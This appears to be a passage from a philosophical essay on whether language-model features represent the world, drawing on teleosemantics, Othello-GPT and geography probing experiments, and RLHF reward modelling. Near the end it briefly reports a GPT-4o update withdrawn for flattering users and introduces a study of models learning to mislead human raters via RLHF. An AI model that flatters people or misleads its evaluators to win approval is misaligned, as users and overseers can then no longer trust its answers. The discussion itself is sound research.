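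Cojocariu's point about selection is therefore stronger than his point about coupling, but it leaves open what adequate language requires. A continuation has to fit what the passage describes as well as the words that usually occur together, so selection for adequate language could produce discourse content. Cojocariu draws the more radical conclusion that organisms achieve a connection to the world through experience, and that a frog already has this connection before anyone attributes content to its states.

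### "Umbrella", "soaked" and "cancelled"

Another argument for worldly content starts from the number of components that read a feature. Suppose one component uses the rain feature to favour "umbrella" after "Anna opened her". Another uses it to favour "soaked" after "when they got home they were", and a third uses it to favour "cancelled" after "the picnic was". Each also responds to the words just before the predicted word, much as the components that favoured "Austin" responded to the request for a capital.

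The feature can't represent that "umbrella" comes next, because it would then be wrong whenever it helped to predict "soaked". A list of all the words it makes more likely would not be a good account of its content either. The list might include "puddle", "wipers" and the French "parapluie", but it would not show what these words have in common.

The method that worked for the representation of the lake looks for a condition that helps explain every consumer's successes. Rain is an excellent candidate because it makes people open umbrellas, soaks them, and ruins picnics. An explanation that mentions rain connects three patterns in the text that would otherwise look unrelated.

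The best textual explanation was that the passage belongs to a kind that tends to continue with certain words. This also covers all three successes, but it comes close to restating what it should explain. It implies that a component was right to favour "umbrella" because words like "umbrella" are likely in such passages. Millikan could defend this explanation as she answered Shea, since a word's likelihood doesn't depend on the component that predicts it. The explanation therefore isn't empty, but it is poor because it gives no reason why "soaked" and "cancelled" go together with "umbrella" while "sunburnt" does not.

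The argument therefore works well against purely textual content. But a passage's describing rain explains the same three successes as rain does, and the two don't always occur together:

| Passage | Is it raining? | Does the passage describe rain? | Does the feature lower the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A true report of a downpour | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A downpour in a novel | No | Yes | Yes |
| An invented excuse about a rained-off match | No | Yes | Yes |
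| A report of a chess match that leaves out the rain outside | Yes | No | No |

The feature helps prediction when the passage describes rain, whether or not any rain fell. In the chess report, a model that favoured "umbrella" because of the real weather would usually make a worse prediction. Adding more components that read the feature in the same way would not change this, since they too would have learned from passages like these. For the feature's content to be about actual rain, some of the components that read it would have to succeed when it rained and fail when it didn't, whatever the passage described.

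The shared condition also doesn't have to match a human concept exactly. If the feature helped with passages about burst pipes and garden sprinklers, its content might be broader than rain. In their blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière take seriously the possibility that the contents of a model's states are partly or even wholly alien to people.

### Novels and flat-earthers

The main objection to the view that features in base models represent the world is that these models must also predict false text. If a flat-earther has just written a paragraph about faked photographs, a sentence that begins "This proves the Earth is" will probably continue with "flat". A feature that represented the Earth's real shape would make this prediction worse if the parts of the model that read it simply favoured the matching word.

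When a model correctly predicts a flat-earther's post, its loss falls as much as when it correctly predicts an encyclopaedia. Its successes with false text therefore help explain why training kept its components. A defender of the argument might compare false text to a beaver's false alarms, but those don't help explain why beavers dive when they hear an alarm.

A theorem in information theory helps to show how much a model would lose by tracking the facts instead of the author. Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, considers an ideal predictor that works from an encoding of the state of the world. An encoding is a summary that may treat different states as the same. The lowest average loss that the predictor can reach has two parts:

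lowest loss = H(next token | state) + excess

The first part, the conditional entropy, is the uncertainty about the next token that would remain even if one knew the full state. The excess measures how much the probabilities of the next token differ between states that the encoding treats as the same. It is zero only if the encoding preserves every distinction between states that affects the training text.

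Suppose that a writer is about to name what she packed, and that the word is always either "umbrella" or "sunglasses". If she believes that it is raining, she writes "umbrella" 80 per cent of the time, and if she believes that it is dry, 20 per cent of the time. Writers believe that it is raining half the time, and one belief in ten is mistaken, in either direction. The full state consists of the weather and the writer's belief. The lowest possible loss then depends on what the encoding preserves:

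| What the encoding preserves | Lowest average loss | Excess |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the weather nor the belief | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| The weather | 0.57 | 0.07 |
| The writer's belief | 0.50 | 0 |
| Both | 0.50 | 0 |

Knowing the weather is useful only because the weather is a good guide to what the writer believes. It adds nothing for a predictor that already knows what the writer believes. In this example, training would favour a feature for the writer's belief over a feature for the weather. But the advantage depends on how often writers are mistaken. If only one belief in a thousand were wrong, the excess for the weather would be less than 0.001, and training would put very little pressure on a model to distinguish the two.

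Discourse content of this kind concerns more than words. One can't explain what it is for a passage to describe rain without mentioning rain, and a passage can describe rain using "downpour" or the French "pluie" instead of "rain". But whether a feature with this content is correct would depend on the weather in the novel being read, not the real weather.

### The poor geographer

One reply draws on Williams's suggestion that a model might start from the true geography even when a text's author is bad at geography. Suppose such an author starts a sentence with "The capital of Australia is". The model would first activate a feature for Canberra, and other components would then use earlier mistakes in the passage to shift the prediction towards "Sydney". The intermediate feature would match the facts even though the final prediction matched the author's false belief.

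Efficiency gives some reason to expect a model to store the facts once and record how each kind of writer departs from them. To use invented figures, suppose that a corpus contains a thousand kinds of writer, each with beliefs about the capitals of 200 countries. A model with a separate list for each kind would need 200,000 entries. If each kind makes ten mistakes, a model with one correct list and a record of the mistakes would need 10,200 entries, about 95 per cent fewer.

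In such a model, false text would be less direct evidence against the view that features represent the world. The components that read the Canberra feature don't have to raise the probability of "Canberra". Their function is to combine a starting point with information about the author, and they may need an accurate starting point even when the author is wrong.

However, the starting point could be what well-informed people write rather than what is true. The two usually coincide, but from the 1920s until 1956, biologists generally believed that humans had 48 chromosomes, when the correct number is 46. A base model trained only on text from those decades would have 48 in its shared list, and would start from 48 to predict the mistakes of people who knew less. Unlike in the example of Poland's capital, the experts are wrong throughout the training text, but the entry for 48 still helps its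 consumers predict that text.

A defender could reply that Millikan's mapping rule applies to the whole list. If most entries helped because they matched the facts, the rule might pair every entry with a fact, and the entry for 48 would be false, like a bee dance that points to a mown meadow. But bees that follow such a dance bring back no nectar, whereas the entry for 48 keeps lowering the loss. A rule that pairs the entries with informed opinion explains both this success and the others, so it seems to be the better candidate. The poor geographer shows that a model can keep a feature for the usual answer separate from the answer it predicts, but not that the feature represents the usual answer as true rather than as widely accepted.

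### Text that the world can correct

Informed opinion is a less plausible content when the next token doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Imagine an automatic log that records rainfall in the hills and, a few hours later, the level of a river below. The latest entry gives 40 millimetres of rain, and the next will give the river's level. If the rain gauge was working, the river rises and the log records a high level. If the gauge was faulty and no rain fell, the level stays normal. Two logs could be identical up to this point and continue differently because it rained in one case and not in the other:

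P(high level | prompt, rain) > P(high level | prompt, no rain)

Here the rain itself passes the test that the weather outside Anna's office failed. A component that uses the rain feature to predict a high level tends to succeed if it really rained, and to fail if the log indicates rain but none fell. The component is much like the frog, whose detector responds to the light that reaches its eye but whose meal depends on the fly. Given the complete corpus, the rain still makes no further difference to the model's weights. But the flies would also make no further difference to the frogs if we fixed everything the frogs saw and everything that reached their stomachs.

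Text by human authors can have the same structure. On Friday a newspaper might forecast a dry weekend, and on Monday it might report that the referee abandoned a match because of mud. A model predicting Monday's report from Friday's paper would do better with a feature that tracked the coming weather than with one that tracked the forecast.

These examples are the best support for the view that prediction can produce content about the world, but they apply only to features whose consumers learned from such text. If the same rain feature also had consumers that learned from novels, the only condition they all shared might again be that the passage describes rain. The feature could also have more than one content, as Bergman allows.

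Board games, where Coelho Mollo and Millière think their claim about base models is most plausible, are a less clear example than the river. The moves so far determine where the pieces are, so identical transcripts can't belong to games with different positions. A feature that tracks the position and one that tracks what the transcript implies about the position would be equally useful for predicting the next move.

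## Experiments on what successful prediction depends on

A component that predicts a river's level may depend on whether it really rained, while one that predicts the next word of a novel depends only on the rain in the story. We can identify these possibilities by argument, but we need experiments to show which of them a particular model uses. An experiment bears on a feature's content only if it establishes what Williams calls causal sensitivity and success relevance.

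Causal sensitivity means that later processing responds to the feature. If slight differences in neurons' colour happened to match the layout of a town, they would still represent nothing, because no process in the brain responds to them. Success relevance means that the system does better at its task when the feature matches one thing in particular. States of a frog's brain might happen to mirror the distances between asteroids in another galaxy. The frog's brain could well respond to those states, but the frog's success at catching food wouldn't depend on whether they matched those distances.

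When researchers replaced a model's Texas features with California features, it answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". This shows that the features affect the model's output, but not that its success depends on the features matching a particular content. A base model succeeds when its loss is low, so an experimenter also has to vary how well a feature matches each candidate content and measure which match the loss depends on.

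### Information, use and misrepresentation

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turned requirements of this kind into experimental procedures. She divides a model at some layer into an upstream part that produces activations and a downstream part that takes them as input. This resembles Millikan's division into producer and consumer, and Harding intends it to suit theories that emphasize either one. She proposes that activations represent a property of the input if they carry information about it, the model uses that information for its task, and the activations could in principle misrepresent the property.

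One of her examples is the sentence "The man with the children … at us", in which a model called BERT has to fill the gap. BERT correctly prefers "waves" to "wave", perhaps because it represents "man" as singular. To test for information, a researcher trains a probe to predict grammatical number from the activations. The amount of information is:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property before seeing the activations, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's expected loss can't be lower than H(Z | h), so the information the activations carry about the property is at least H(Z) minus that loss. If singular and plural are equally common, H(Z) is 0.69 nats, and a probe with an average loss of 0.10 nats shows that the activations carry at least 0.59 nats.

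To test for use, the researcher alters the activations so that probes become less certain about number, then checks whether the model's output gets worse. If BERT uses number, it should now give "waves" and "wave" roughly equal probabilities. The alteration must leave other information intact. If it also scrambled information about which words depend on which, worse output wouldn't show that BERT had been using number. Nobody can directly observe how the downstream part of the model decodes an activation, so Harding uses a set of plausible probes as stand-ins for it.

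To test for misrepresentation, researchers can correct the activations and check whether the model does better. Suppose BERT wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects it has mistaken "waltzes" for a verb. If pushing the activations towards "noun" improves the judgement, the original activations misrepresented the word.

Other writers doubt that this last condition is needed. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves it out because representation and misrepresentation do not explain anything on their own. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) treats it as redundant for deciding when a model's internal states count as beliefs. Someone who accepts Millikan's theory has more reason to keep it, since on that theory a feature can be active when the condition it represents does not hold.

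However, to correct an activation, the researcher must already know the correct value. Nobody disputes what that is for grammatical number. For the traveller who writes home from Kraków and believes she is in Warsaw, it is "Warsaw" if the feature represents her belief and "Kraków" if it represents her location. A researcher who took the values from a map would be assuming that the feature is about the world. Harding's procedures can help to choose between candidate contents only if the researcher repeats them with each candidate's values and compares the results.

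### A board that the model never saw

The best-known experiments of this kind concern Othello, a game for two players on a board of 64 squares. A player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of her own, and the trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small eight-layer model, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from a list of the moves so far. They gave it neither the rules nor a picture of the board. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre, which already hold discs at the start.

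Li and colleagues trained one version on about 140,000 championship games and another on 20 million synthetic games, in which a program chose legal moves at random. The synthetic version's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for an untrained network and about 5 per cent for the championship version. To check that the model had not memorized games, they trained another version after removing every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. On the omitted games, it made illegal predictions only 0.02 per cent of the time.

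They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes, which only add up weighted activations, did poorly. Probes with an extra layer had an error rate of 1.7 per cent on the synthetic version, compared with 26.2 per cent on an untrained network.

Goldstein and Levinstein raise the possibility that the activations contain only the list of moves, and that such a probe learns the rules of Othello during training and computes the board from the moves. The poor result on the untrained network is some evidence against this, because that network's activations also preserve information about the moves.

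The interventions are better evidence. For each of 1,000 unfinished games, Li and colleagues picked a square and adjusted the activations until the probe classified its state differently. They repeated the adjustment in successive layers because later layers tended to restore the original state. They then compared the legal moves on the altered board with the same number of the model's most probable moves, counting as errors each illegal move the model included and each legal one it left out. The adjustment reduced the average number of errors, judged against the altered board, from 2.68 to 0.12. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game can produce, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

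A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler representation of the board in the same model. They trained linear probes to classify each disc as the current player's or the opponent's, instead of as black or white. Accuracy rose from about 75 per cent to 99.6 per cent in the best layer. Adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations changed the model's predictions as effectively as the earlier, more complex method, and reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10.

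This result fits Millikan's emphasis on consumers. The same disc can help one player trap a line or be part of a line that the other player traps, so a component that predicts legal moves needs information about whose disc it is. The result also makes it less likely that the probes computed the board state themselves, because a linear probe is too simple to apply the rules of Othello.

Nanda and colleagues also found that the model doesn't always use its board features to predict legal moves. From about the thirtieth move, it often identified the legal moves in an earlier layer than the first one from which the complete board could be decoded. Most empty squares are legal moves towards the end of a game, so a cruder method may be enough. Yet when they altered these features in 1,000 late positions, the predictions still matched the altered board, with an average of 0.11 errors. The model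 seems to have more than one way to predict legal moves, and on Millikan's theory only the successful predictions that used the board features would help determine what those features represent.

### Whether the board is outside the text

The Othello results rule out some textual contents. The feature for a square can't represent that a particular move is likely, because a disc on that square makes some moves legal and others illegal, depending on the rest of the board. It also can't represent how often moves occur together in the training games, since the model responded correctly to boards that never occur in any game.

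This doesn't show that the features are about something outside the text. Nobody played the synthetic games, so there were no players or discs for the features to be about. The moves also determine the board position, so a feature about the board and one about what the moves imply would be equally useful for prediction.

The boards that no legal game can produce don't favor worldly content over discourse content, even though no list of moves corresponds to them. The model has a feature for each square, and each feature could represent that the moves so far leave an opponent's disc on that square. Together, such features could represent a position that no list of moves would produce, but each would still be about what the moves imply, which is a simple form of discourse content.

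Championship games are a better place to look for content about the world, since people actually played them. If a recorder writes down the wrong square for one move, the players will go on making moves that are legal on their own board, but some of these will be illegal on the board that the transcript implies. The next token then depends on the board the players are using. A model could have features about that board if its training included enough transcripts of this kind and some of its components learned to recover from the recorder's mistakes. However, the best evidence about Othello-GPT comes from the version trained on synthetic games, which contain no such mistakes.

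In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the Othello experiments to larger models, training seven language models on the game, including versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They worried that probes pick up accidental correlations, so they instead tested whether one model's activations could be aligned with another's. They report accuracy of up to 99 per cent without any matched examples, and regard this as a counterexample to the claim that a system trained on one kind of data can't connect its symbols to anything.

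That conclusion is too strong. The agreement is good evidence that different models extract the same structure from the same lists of moves, but they would also agree if that structure were only what the moves imply. After training on all the synthetic games, every model in Yuan and Søgaard's study had an error rate below 0.1 per cent when predicting a single move, but between 2.8 and 6.2 per cent when predicting two moves in a row. This is hard to explain if the models simply use an accurate internal board to predict each move.

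*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) proposes a different test, called an inductive bias probe. Researchers repeatedly fit a trained model to small synthetic datasets and check how it extends the pattern to new inputs. For example, a model trained on the paths of planets may predict the next position well. If it has also learned Newtonian mechanics, it should tend to extend new patterns in ways consistent with those laws. In Othello, a model that has learned to track the board should treat two different lists of moves alike if they lead to the same position.

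The inductive bias probe tests how a model uses information when it learns something new, not only whether the information is present. But the extra fitting creates new consumers, whereas Millikan's theory assigns content by the consumers that explain why training kept a feature. Training could have kept a feature because it helped predict positions in the sky, even if the feature also turns out to be convenient for calculating forces. The probe is therefore better evidence about how a model organizes its knowledge than about what its features were for.

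### From countries to capitals

Experiments on ordinary language involve messier relations than the rules of a game. In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) studied how models recall capital cities. They gave GPT2-Medium, a small and early base model, a question about France's capital with its answer, followed by the same question about Poland. They applied the prediction head to each layer. The top word was "Poland" at layer 18 and "Warsaw" after the feed-forward network in layer 19 had added its output.

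To find out what that output did, the researchers copied it into a prompt that had nothing to do with capitals. The prompt repeated the words "table mug free China" and stopped just before the next "China". Normally the model would continue with "China". When they replaced the outputs of the feed-forward networks in layers 18 to 23 with the vector from the question about Poland, the model produced "Beijing", although the same vector had led to "Warsaw" in the original prompt.

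The right capital became the model's top word for only 21.3 per cent of the countries and territories tested, though its typical rank improved from about tenth to about third. In about 37 per cent of cases the vector had no real effect, and occasionally it produced the wrong city, such as Vienna for Armenia. The vector worked better for putting a word into capital letters, where the right answer ranked first 53.5 per cent of the time.

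Merullo and colleagues suspect that many of the failures involve countries that people seldom mention, for which training had not created a strong association. This would fit textual content, but it would also fit worldly content, because a model that learns about the world from text has less opportunity to learn the capital of a country that few people write about. "Vienna" doesn't help decide between them either, because it is neither the capital of Armenia nor the word that people usually write there.

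The study does bear on discourse content. When the answer was in the prompt, the researchers could remove some of the feed-forward networks with comparatively little effect. The mechanism seems to retrieve something stored during training, not something stated in the current passage. Its content is therefore more likely to be a general fact, either about countries and their capitals or about how people write about them. Williams takes the study as evidence of causal sensitivity to a relation between vectors, but the study was not designed to show which external relation the model's success depends on.

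### Latitude and longitude

Places are also related by distance and direction, which gives experimenters more to measure. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) analysed Llama 2 models using three datasets about places and three about times. It found directions in the models' activations along which places lined up by location and events by date. Along the date direction, a prompt about an event produced activity between the levels for earlier and later events.

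In a 2012 study that Gurnee and Tegmark cite, Max Louwerse and Nick Benesh argued that the text of *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the spatial structure of Middle-earth. If a model can form a map of an invented place from a novel, then finding a map of a real place in a model doesn't settle whether the map's content is geography or what people write about geography.

Critics also objected that the correlations might have no effect on what the models do. In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) responded by intervening on two other models, DeBERTa and GPT-Neo. They trained probes to read latitude and longitude from the activations for a city's name. For a prompt that mentioned Tokyo, for example, they pushed the activations towards or away from the values the probe associated with Tokyo's real coordinates, then asked the model to complete a sentence about which country the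 city was in.

Pushing the activations away from the real coordinates made the answers much worse, and pushing them towards the real coordinates made the answers slightly better. Both effects were statistically significant. Chen and colleagues suggest that the improvement was small because the models were already close to the best they could do. The improvement is arguably the more informative result, because almost any large disturbance can damage a network's output, but a push in an arbitrary direction would seldom improve it.

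Williams makes two objections to treating this as evidence of worldly content. First, neither model had been fine-tuned on human feedback, so by his account their task was to produce probable words. Second, he argues that Chen and colleagues should have scored the answers by how probable they were rather than by whether they were true. Chen and colleagues also report an effect on next-word prediction, and a score based on the words people actually write would partly answer the second objection.

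His other objection is harder to answer. The experiment varied only the match with real geography and did not compare it with any alternative. Cities that are close together tend to appear in the same texts, so the push towards Tokyo's coordinates may also have been a push towards the words that usually appear with "Tokyo".

Perth in Western Australia would make a good test because it is slightly nearer to Jakarta than to Sydney, although people presumably mention it much more often with Sydney. Representing Perth close to the cities people mention with it would help a model complete "Perth is located in the country of", but an accurate map would be more useful for predicting how long a flight from Perth to Jakarta takes. An experimenter could shift the activations for "Perth" toward its position in each of these arrangements and test whether the shift that improves prediction depends on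 the question.

### Comparing the facts with the word statistics

Williams proposes a general comparison of this kind, which requires cases where the facts differ from what word statistics suggest. For example, Canberra is the capital of Australia, but people probably mention Sydney with Australia more often. Abuja is the capital of Nigeria, but people probably mention Lagos with Nigeria more often.

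The experimenter picks a layer and works out how to change its activations so that they match the real pairs of countries and capitals more closely. She also works out a change that would make them match the pairs of words that most often occur together. She then makes each change separately and measures how much it reduces the loss:

gain from facts = L(h) − L(h + f)

gain from word pairs = L(h) − L(h + w)

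Here h is the original activation, f is a push towards the real pairs, w is a push of similar size towards the frequent pairs, and L is the average loss over a range of relevant passages. If the model's success depends on matching the facts, adding f to h should lower L more than adding w does, at some layer. Weakening the match with the facts should also raise L more than weakening the match with the frequent pairs.

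Suppose, to use invented figures, that text beginning "The capital of Australia is" continues with "Canberra" 90 per cent of the time and with "Sydney" the other 10 per cent. The model gives all its probability to these two words, and the pushes have the following effects:

| Activation at the chosen layer | Probability of "Canberra" | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| Pushed towards the real capitals | 0.85 | 0.34 |
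| Pushed towards the frequent pairs | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The facts improve the loss by about 0.11, while the push towards the frequent pairs worsens it by about 0.25. With these results, the experimenter could reject the hypothesis that the layer relies on how often two words occur together.

She couldn't yet reject textual content in general, because "Canberra" is also what usually follows the whole phrase "The capital of Australia is". A feature about how such sentences continue would produce the same results as a feature about capitals. The frequent pairs aren't purely textual either. Lagos is Nigeria's largest city, so a push towards "Lagos" could improve the match with that fact.

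The layer also matters, because a push towards "Canberra" close to the prediction head may only raise that word's logit. The loss would then fall whenever "Canberra" came next, whatever the feature was about. Pushing a middle layer and scoring other words would be more informative. One such word is "harbour" in a passage about the capital, since Sydney has a harbour and Canberra doesn't. If predictions improved on many such words, that would show that several consumers rely on the match.

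A sharper test would use passages by people who are bad at geography, such as one whose author is about to write that the capital of Australia is Sydney. If a middle layer's "Canberra" feature feeds directly into the prediction, strengthening it will raise the loss. But if the model starts from the real capital and adjusts its answer to suit the author, as Williams suggested it might, strengthening the feature could make "Sydney" more probable and so lower the loss. If that happened, the components would be relying on the correct answer even when the text gives the wrong one.

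Even this result wouldn't show whether successful prediction depends on the truth or on informed opinion. To separate the two, the experimenter could train a small model on many river logs, where the next token doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Some of the logs would contain readings from faulty rain gauges, so she could then select entries where the gauge recorded rain but none fell.

Suppose that after such an entry the model gives a probability of 0.9 to a high river level and 0.1 to a normal one, and the level is normal. The loss is then 2.30. If the experimenter pushes the rain feature towards "no rain" and the probability of a normal level rises to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.11. Pushing the feature towards the gauge's reading would raise the loss. She could then repeat the experiment with stories, where the loss should depend on whether the feature matches the weather in the story,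 regardless of the real weather. If the same feature showed both patterns, its consumers would have different success conditions.

The model would need to be trained on the logs, since on Millikan's theory content depends on past successes. If it had been trained only on logs from perfect gauges, nothing in its history would support the claim that it represents real rain rather than recorded rain.

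### Truth, plausibility and assertion

The same problem arises for researchers who look for a direction that marks statements as true. A direction that separates true statements from false ones in a test set may instead mark statements that people are likely to write, or statements that the passage endorses. These properties usually go together, so the test set has to include cases where they don't:

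| Statement and setting | True? | Likely to be written? | Asserted in the passage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Warsaw is the capital of Poland", in an encyclopaedia | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Sydney is the capital of Australia", in a poor geographer's essay | No | Fairly likely | Yes |
| "Warsaw is the capital of Poland", which a character in a novel correctly denies | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Perth is nearer to Jakarta than to Sydney", in an atlas | Yes | No | Yes |

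A probe would probably do badly on the atlas if it had learned to recognize plausible statements, and on the geographer's essay if it had learned to recognize assertions.

Accuracy on such a test would satisfy only the first of Harding's conditions. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* likewise requires that a belief-like state be accurate and that the model use it. An experimenter can test for use by making the state less accurate and checking whether the model's answers get worse. But use is harder to establish for beliefs than for grammar, because the overall procedure that would connect a belief to the output is still unclear. A singular subject takes a singular verb in almost any passage, but a model with a true belief about Australia's capital may need to output "Canberra" in one passage and "Sydney" in another.

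A base model also has to predict text from novels and from authors who are mistaken, so what the passage asserts will often be the most useful of the three properties. To show that a direction tracks truth itself, an experimenter would have to find consumers that perform better when the direction carries the truth on questions that informed writers get wrong.

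## Human raters and the content of fine-tuned features

In prediction training, predicting a true sentence lowers the loss only if an author wrote it. In fine-tuning on human judgements, however, a rater can prefer an answer because it is true. If training kept a component because it helped to produce true answers, the component's success may depend on the world. This depends on what determines the raters' preferences and how those preferences affect the weights.

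### From a rater's choice to the model's weights

Suppose developers are fine-tuning a chatbot and one of their prompts is "Which city is further north, Rome or New York?" The answer is Rome, by just over one degree of latitude, but many people think it's New York because its winters are colder.

The chatbot first generates two answers. Components in its layers read its features as usual. One might read a feature that varies with a city's latitude and raise the probability of whichever city has the higher value. The weights don't change during this step.

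A human rater then reads the prompt and both answers and picks the better one. The developers may have asked her to look for helpful, honest and harmless answers. She sees only text, so she would make the same choice if a different network had written the same two answers.

The developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a separate network that reads a prompt and an answer and produces a single score. A common formula relates the scores to the raters' preferences:

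P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. A training program adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the raters' choices. If 80 per cent of raters prefer answer A, the best-fitting gap between the scores is the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.39. The reward model has its own features but doesn't read the chatbot's. Williams describes it as a proxy that stands in for the raters and supplies the feedback in the rest of the training.

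Finally, the chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program changes the chatbot's weights to increase:

average reward − β × (departure from the original probabilities)

The second term penalizes the chatbot for changing too much, and β sets the size of the penalty. The program calculates how each weight affects this total, much as it did with the loss. A component that reads the latitude feature becomes stronger if it makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some developers instead use direct preference optimization, which adjusts the chatbot's weights from the raters' choices without a separate reward model.

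The raters' choices change what counts as success for the components that read features, though the raters never read features themselves. In prediction training, those components succeeded by favouring the token that an author wrote, whereas in fine-tuning they succeed by making the chatbot's answers score well.

### Penalties for false answers

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that these new standards depend on the world. If raters reward truthful answers, the model acquires the ultimate function of producing factually correct statements. A false statement is then a failure, even if it is likely text. In a later blog post, they extend the argument to internal states, which persist through fine-tuning because the information they carry helps the model give true answers.

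Williams reaches a similar conclusion from the outputs that fine-tuning selects against. These tend to be false or incoherent answers, and in his view they are selected against for that reason. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków and the raters knew this but most writers didn't, the raters would mark "Warsaw" down even though it was still the more likely word. Williams therefore thinks that an experimenter who strengthens the match between a fine-tuned model's features and the facts should measure whether its answers become more accurate rather than more probable.

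*Large language models and linguistic intentionality* objects that fine-tuning is a "relatively marginal procedure", and that base models are already so impressive that it would be odd if this last stage were what gave them content. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that how impressive a system is doesn't settle whether it has content. Many simple organisms have states with content, and a complex system could produce impressive outputs without any. This reply is convincing because, on a historical theory, a short period of selection can establish a function as long as it selects for the right thing.

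Cojocariu also objects that a fine-tuned model borrows its connection to the world from the raters and has none of its own. A truffle dog is trained in a similar way. It gets a biscuit when its handler recognizes a truffle, and doesn't benefit from the truffle itself, yet it would be strange to deny that it has learned to find truffles. Cojocariu could answer that the dog smells the truffle, whereas the model receives only words. But that is his earlier point about causal coupling, and it doesn't show that a reward loses its connection to the world when it depends on a person's judgement.

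### When the raters share a mistake

Suppose now that 80 per cent of the raters believe New York is further north than Rome, and that they choose accordingly without checking. The accurate answer loses four comparisons in five. The reward model learns to score "New York" about 1.39 higher than "Rome", and the final step then changes the chatbot's answers. With the penalty that developers commonly use, the best possible result gives each answer a new probability proportional to:

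original probability × e^(reward / β)

If the chatbot originally answered "Rome" 60 per cent of the time, the outcome depends on the size of the penalty:

| Stage | Probability of "Rome" | Probability of "New York" |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| After fine-tuning, β = 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| After fine-tuning, β = 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.91 |

"Rome" loses because the raters think it is false. A false answer loses only if the raters recognize it as false, so Williams's claim that fine-tuning selects against answers for being false needs a qualification.

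This case supports the competing claim in *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* that fine-tuning redirects a model's representations towards human beliefs, as people express them in text and in their judgements of outputs. Once we know an answer and what the raters believe, the facts tell us nothing more about the reward:

P(reward | answer, raters' belief, fact) = P(reward | answer, raters' belief)

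The raters' beliefs thus screen off the world from the reward, as the corpus screened it off from the weights in prediction training.

Coelho Mollo and Millière might say that a few shared mistakes matter no more than a beaver's false alarms. But "New York" earned its full reward, unlike a false alarm. Suppose the raters share a belief about each of a thousand questions, and 950 of these beliefs are true. Pairing the model's states with the raters' beliefs explains its rewards on all thousand questions, while pairing them with the facts explains its rewards on only 950.

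### Whether the raters' reliability matters

The raters' beliefs were true on 950 questions, and the obvious explanation is that people learn about the world. On Millikan's theory, this learning is a background cause of the model's success, like the rain that fell before the bees found nectar. If the raters' beliefs are the condition that directly accounts for the reward, their reliability explains only how those beliefs came to match the facts. Reliability alone is therefore not enough to make the facts part of the direct explanation of the model's success.

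But taking the nearest cause of a reward as the condition for success also causes trouble. The truffle dog gets its biscuit whenever the handler believes it has found a truffle, so his belief screens off the truffle from the biscuit. By the same reasoning, the dog's state would be about the handler's belief. That is hard to accept if he only slips occasionally, for instance when he is tired. It is more plausible if he always mistakes a certain worthless fungus for a truffle, since the dog will then learn to find both.

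Raters' errors can likewise be independent or shared. If each rater had an independent 20 per cent chance of choosing the wrong city, the reward model would score "Rome" 1.39 higher, and the chatbot would learn the right answer despite the errors. If 80 per cent of raters shared the mistake, the wrong city would score 1.39 higher. The best explanation of what training strengthened has to include a shared error, because it is a regular pattern that training can learn, but can leave out random errors, which mostly cancel out.

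Raters can also check an answer. Suppose a rater has no idea when it gets dark in Vilnius in mid-December. The chatbot's answer is shortly before four in the afternoon, she finds the same time in a table of sunsets, and she approves. What she believed before she looked doesn't determine her verdict:

P(reward | answer, earlier belief, fact) ≠ P(reward | answer, earlier belief)

If Vilnius were further south, the sun would set later there, the table would give a later time, and she would reject the same answer. So the fact makes a difference to the reward, as the rain did to the river log. Rewards can depend on facts more directly when they come from automatic checks, such as running a program, or from a robot's physical actions.

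The Vilnius example raises a further problem for the view that features are about raters' beliefs. The latitude feature helped to produce the answer, but the rater probably has no belief about the city's latitude, in which case such a belief can't explain her approval. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* can partly avoid this problem, because its claim covers beliefs that people express in text, including those of whoever published the table. Yet astronomers calculate such tables from the real latitude, and the tables would be useless if they recorded only a common opinion. The case for worldly content is therefore stronger for features in the middle of a model, whose contents raters may never have considered, than for the final answer.

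Developers provide another level of selection. If they keep a feedback procedure because it produces accurate answers, the procedure could give features a function concerned with accuracy, just as an inborn mechanism gives the rat's aversion to soap its function. Developers sometimes reject changes that win approval for the wrong reasons. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of its release because the model had become too flattering, which the company partly blamed on a new reward signal based on users' ratings. But developers can reject only the faults they notice. If they too mistakenly believe that New York is further north than Rome, they will keep a procedure that teaches the model this error.

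### How closely approval follows truth

How much these arguments matter in practice depends on how often raters approve false answers or reject true ones. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with questions about long passages and with programming problems. They asked people to judge within three to ten minutes whether a model's answers were correct, and compared the judgements with known solutions.

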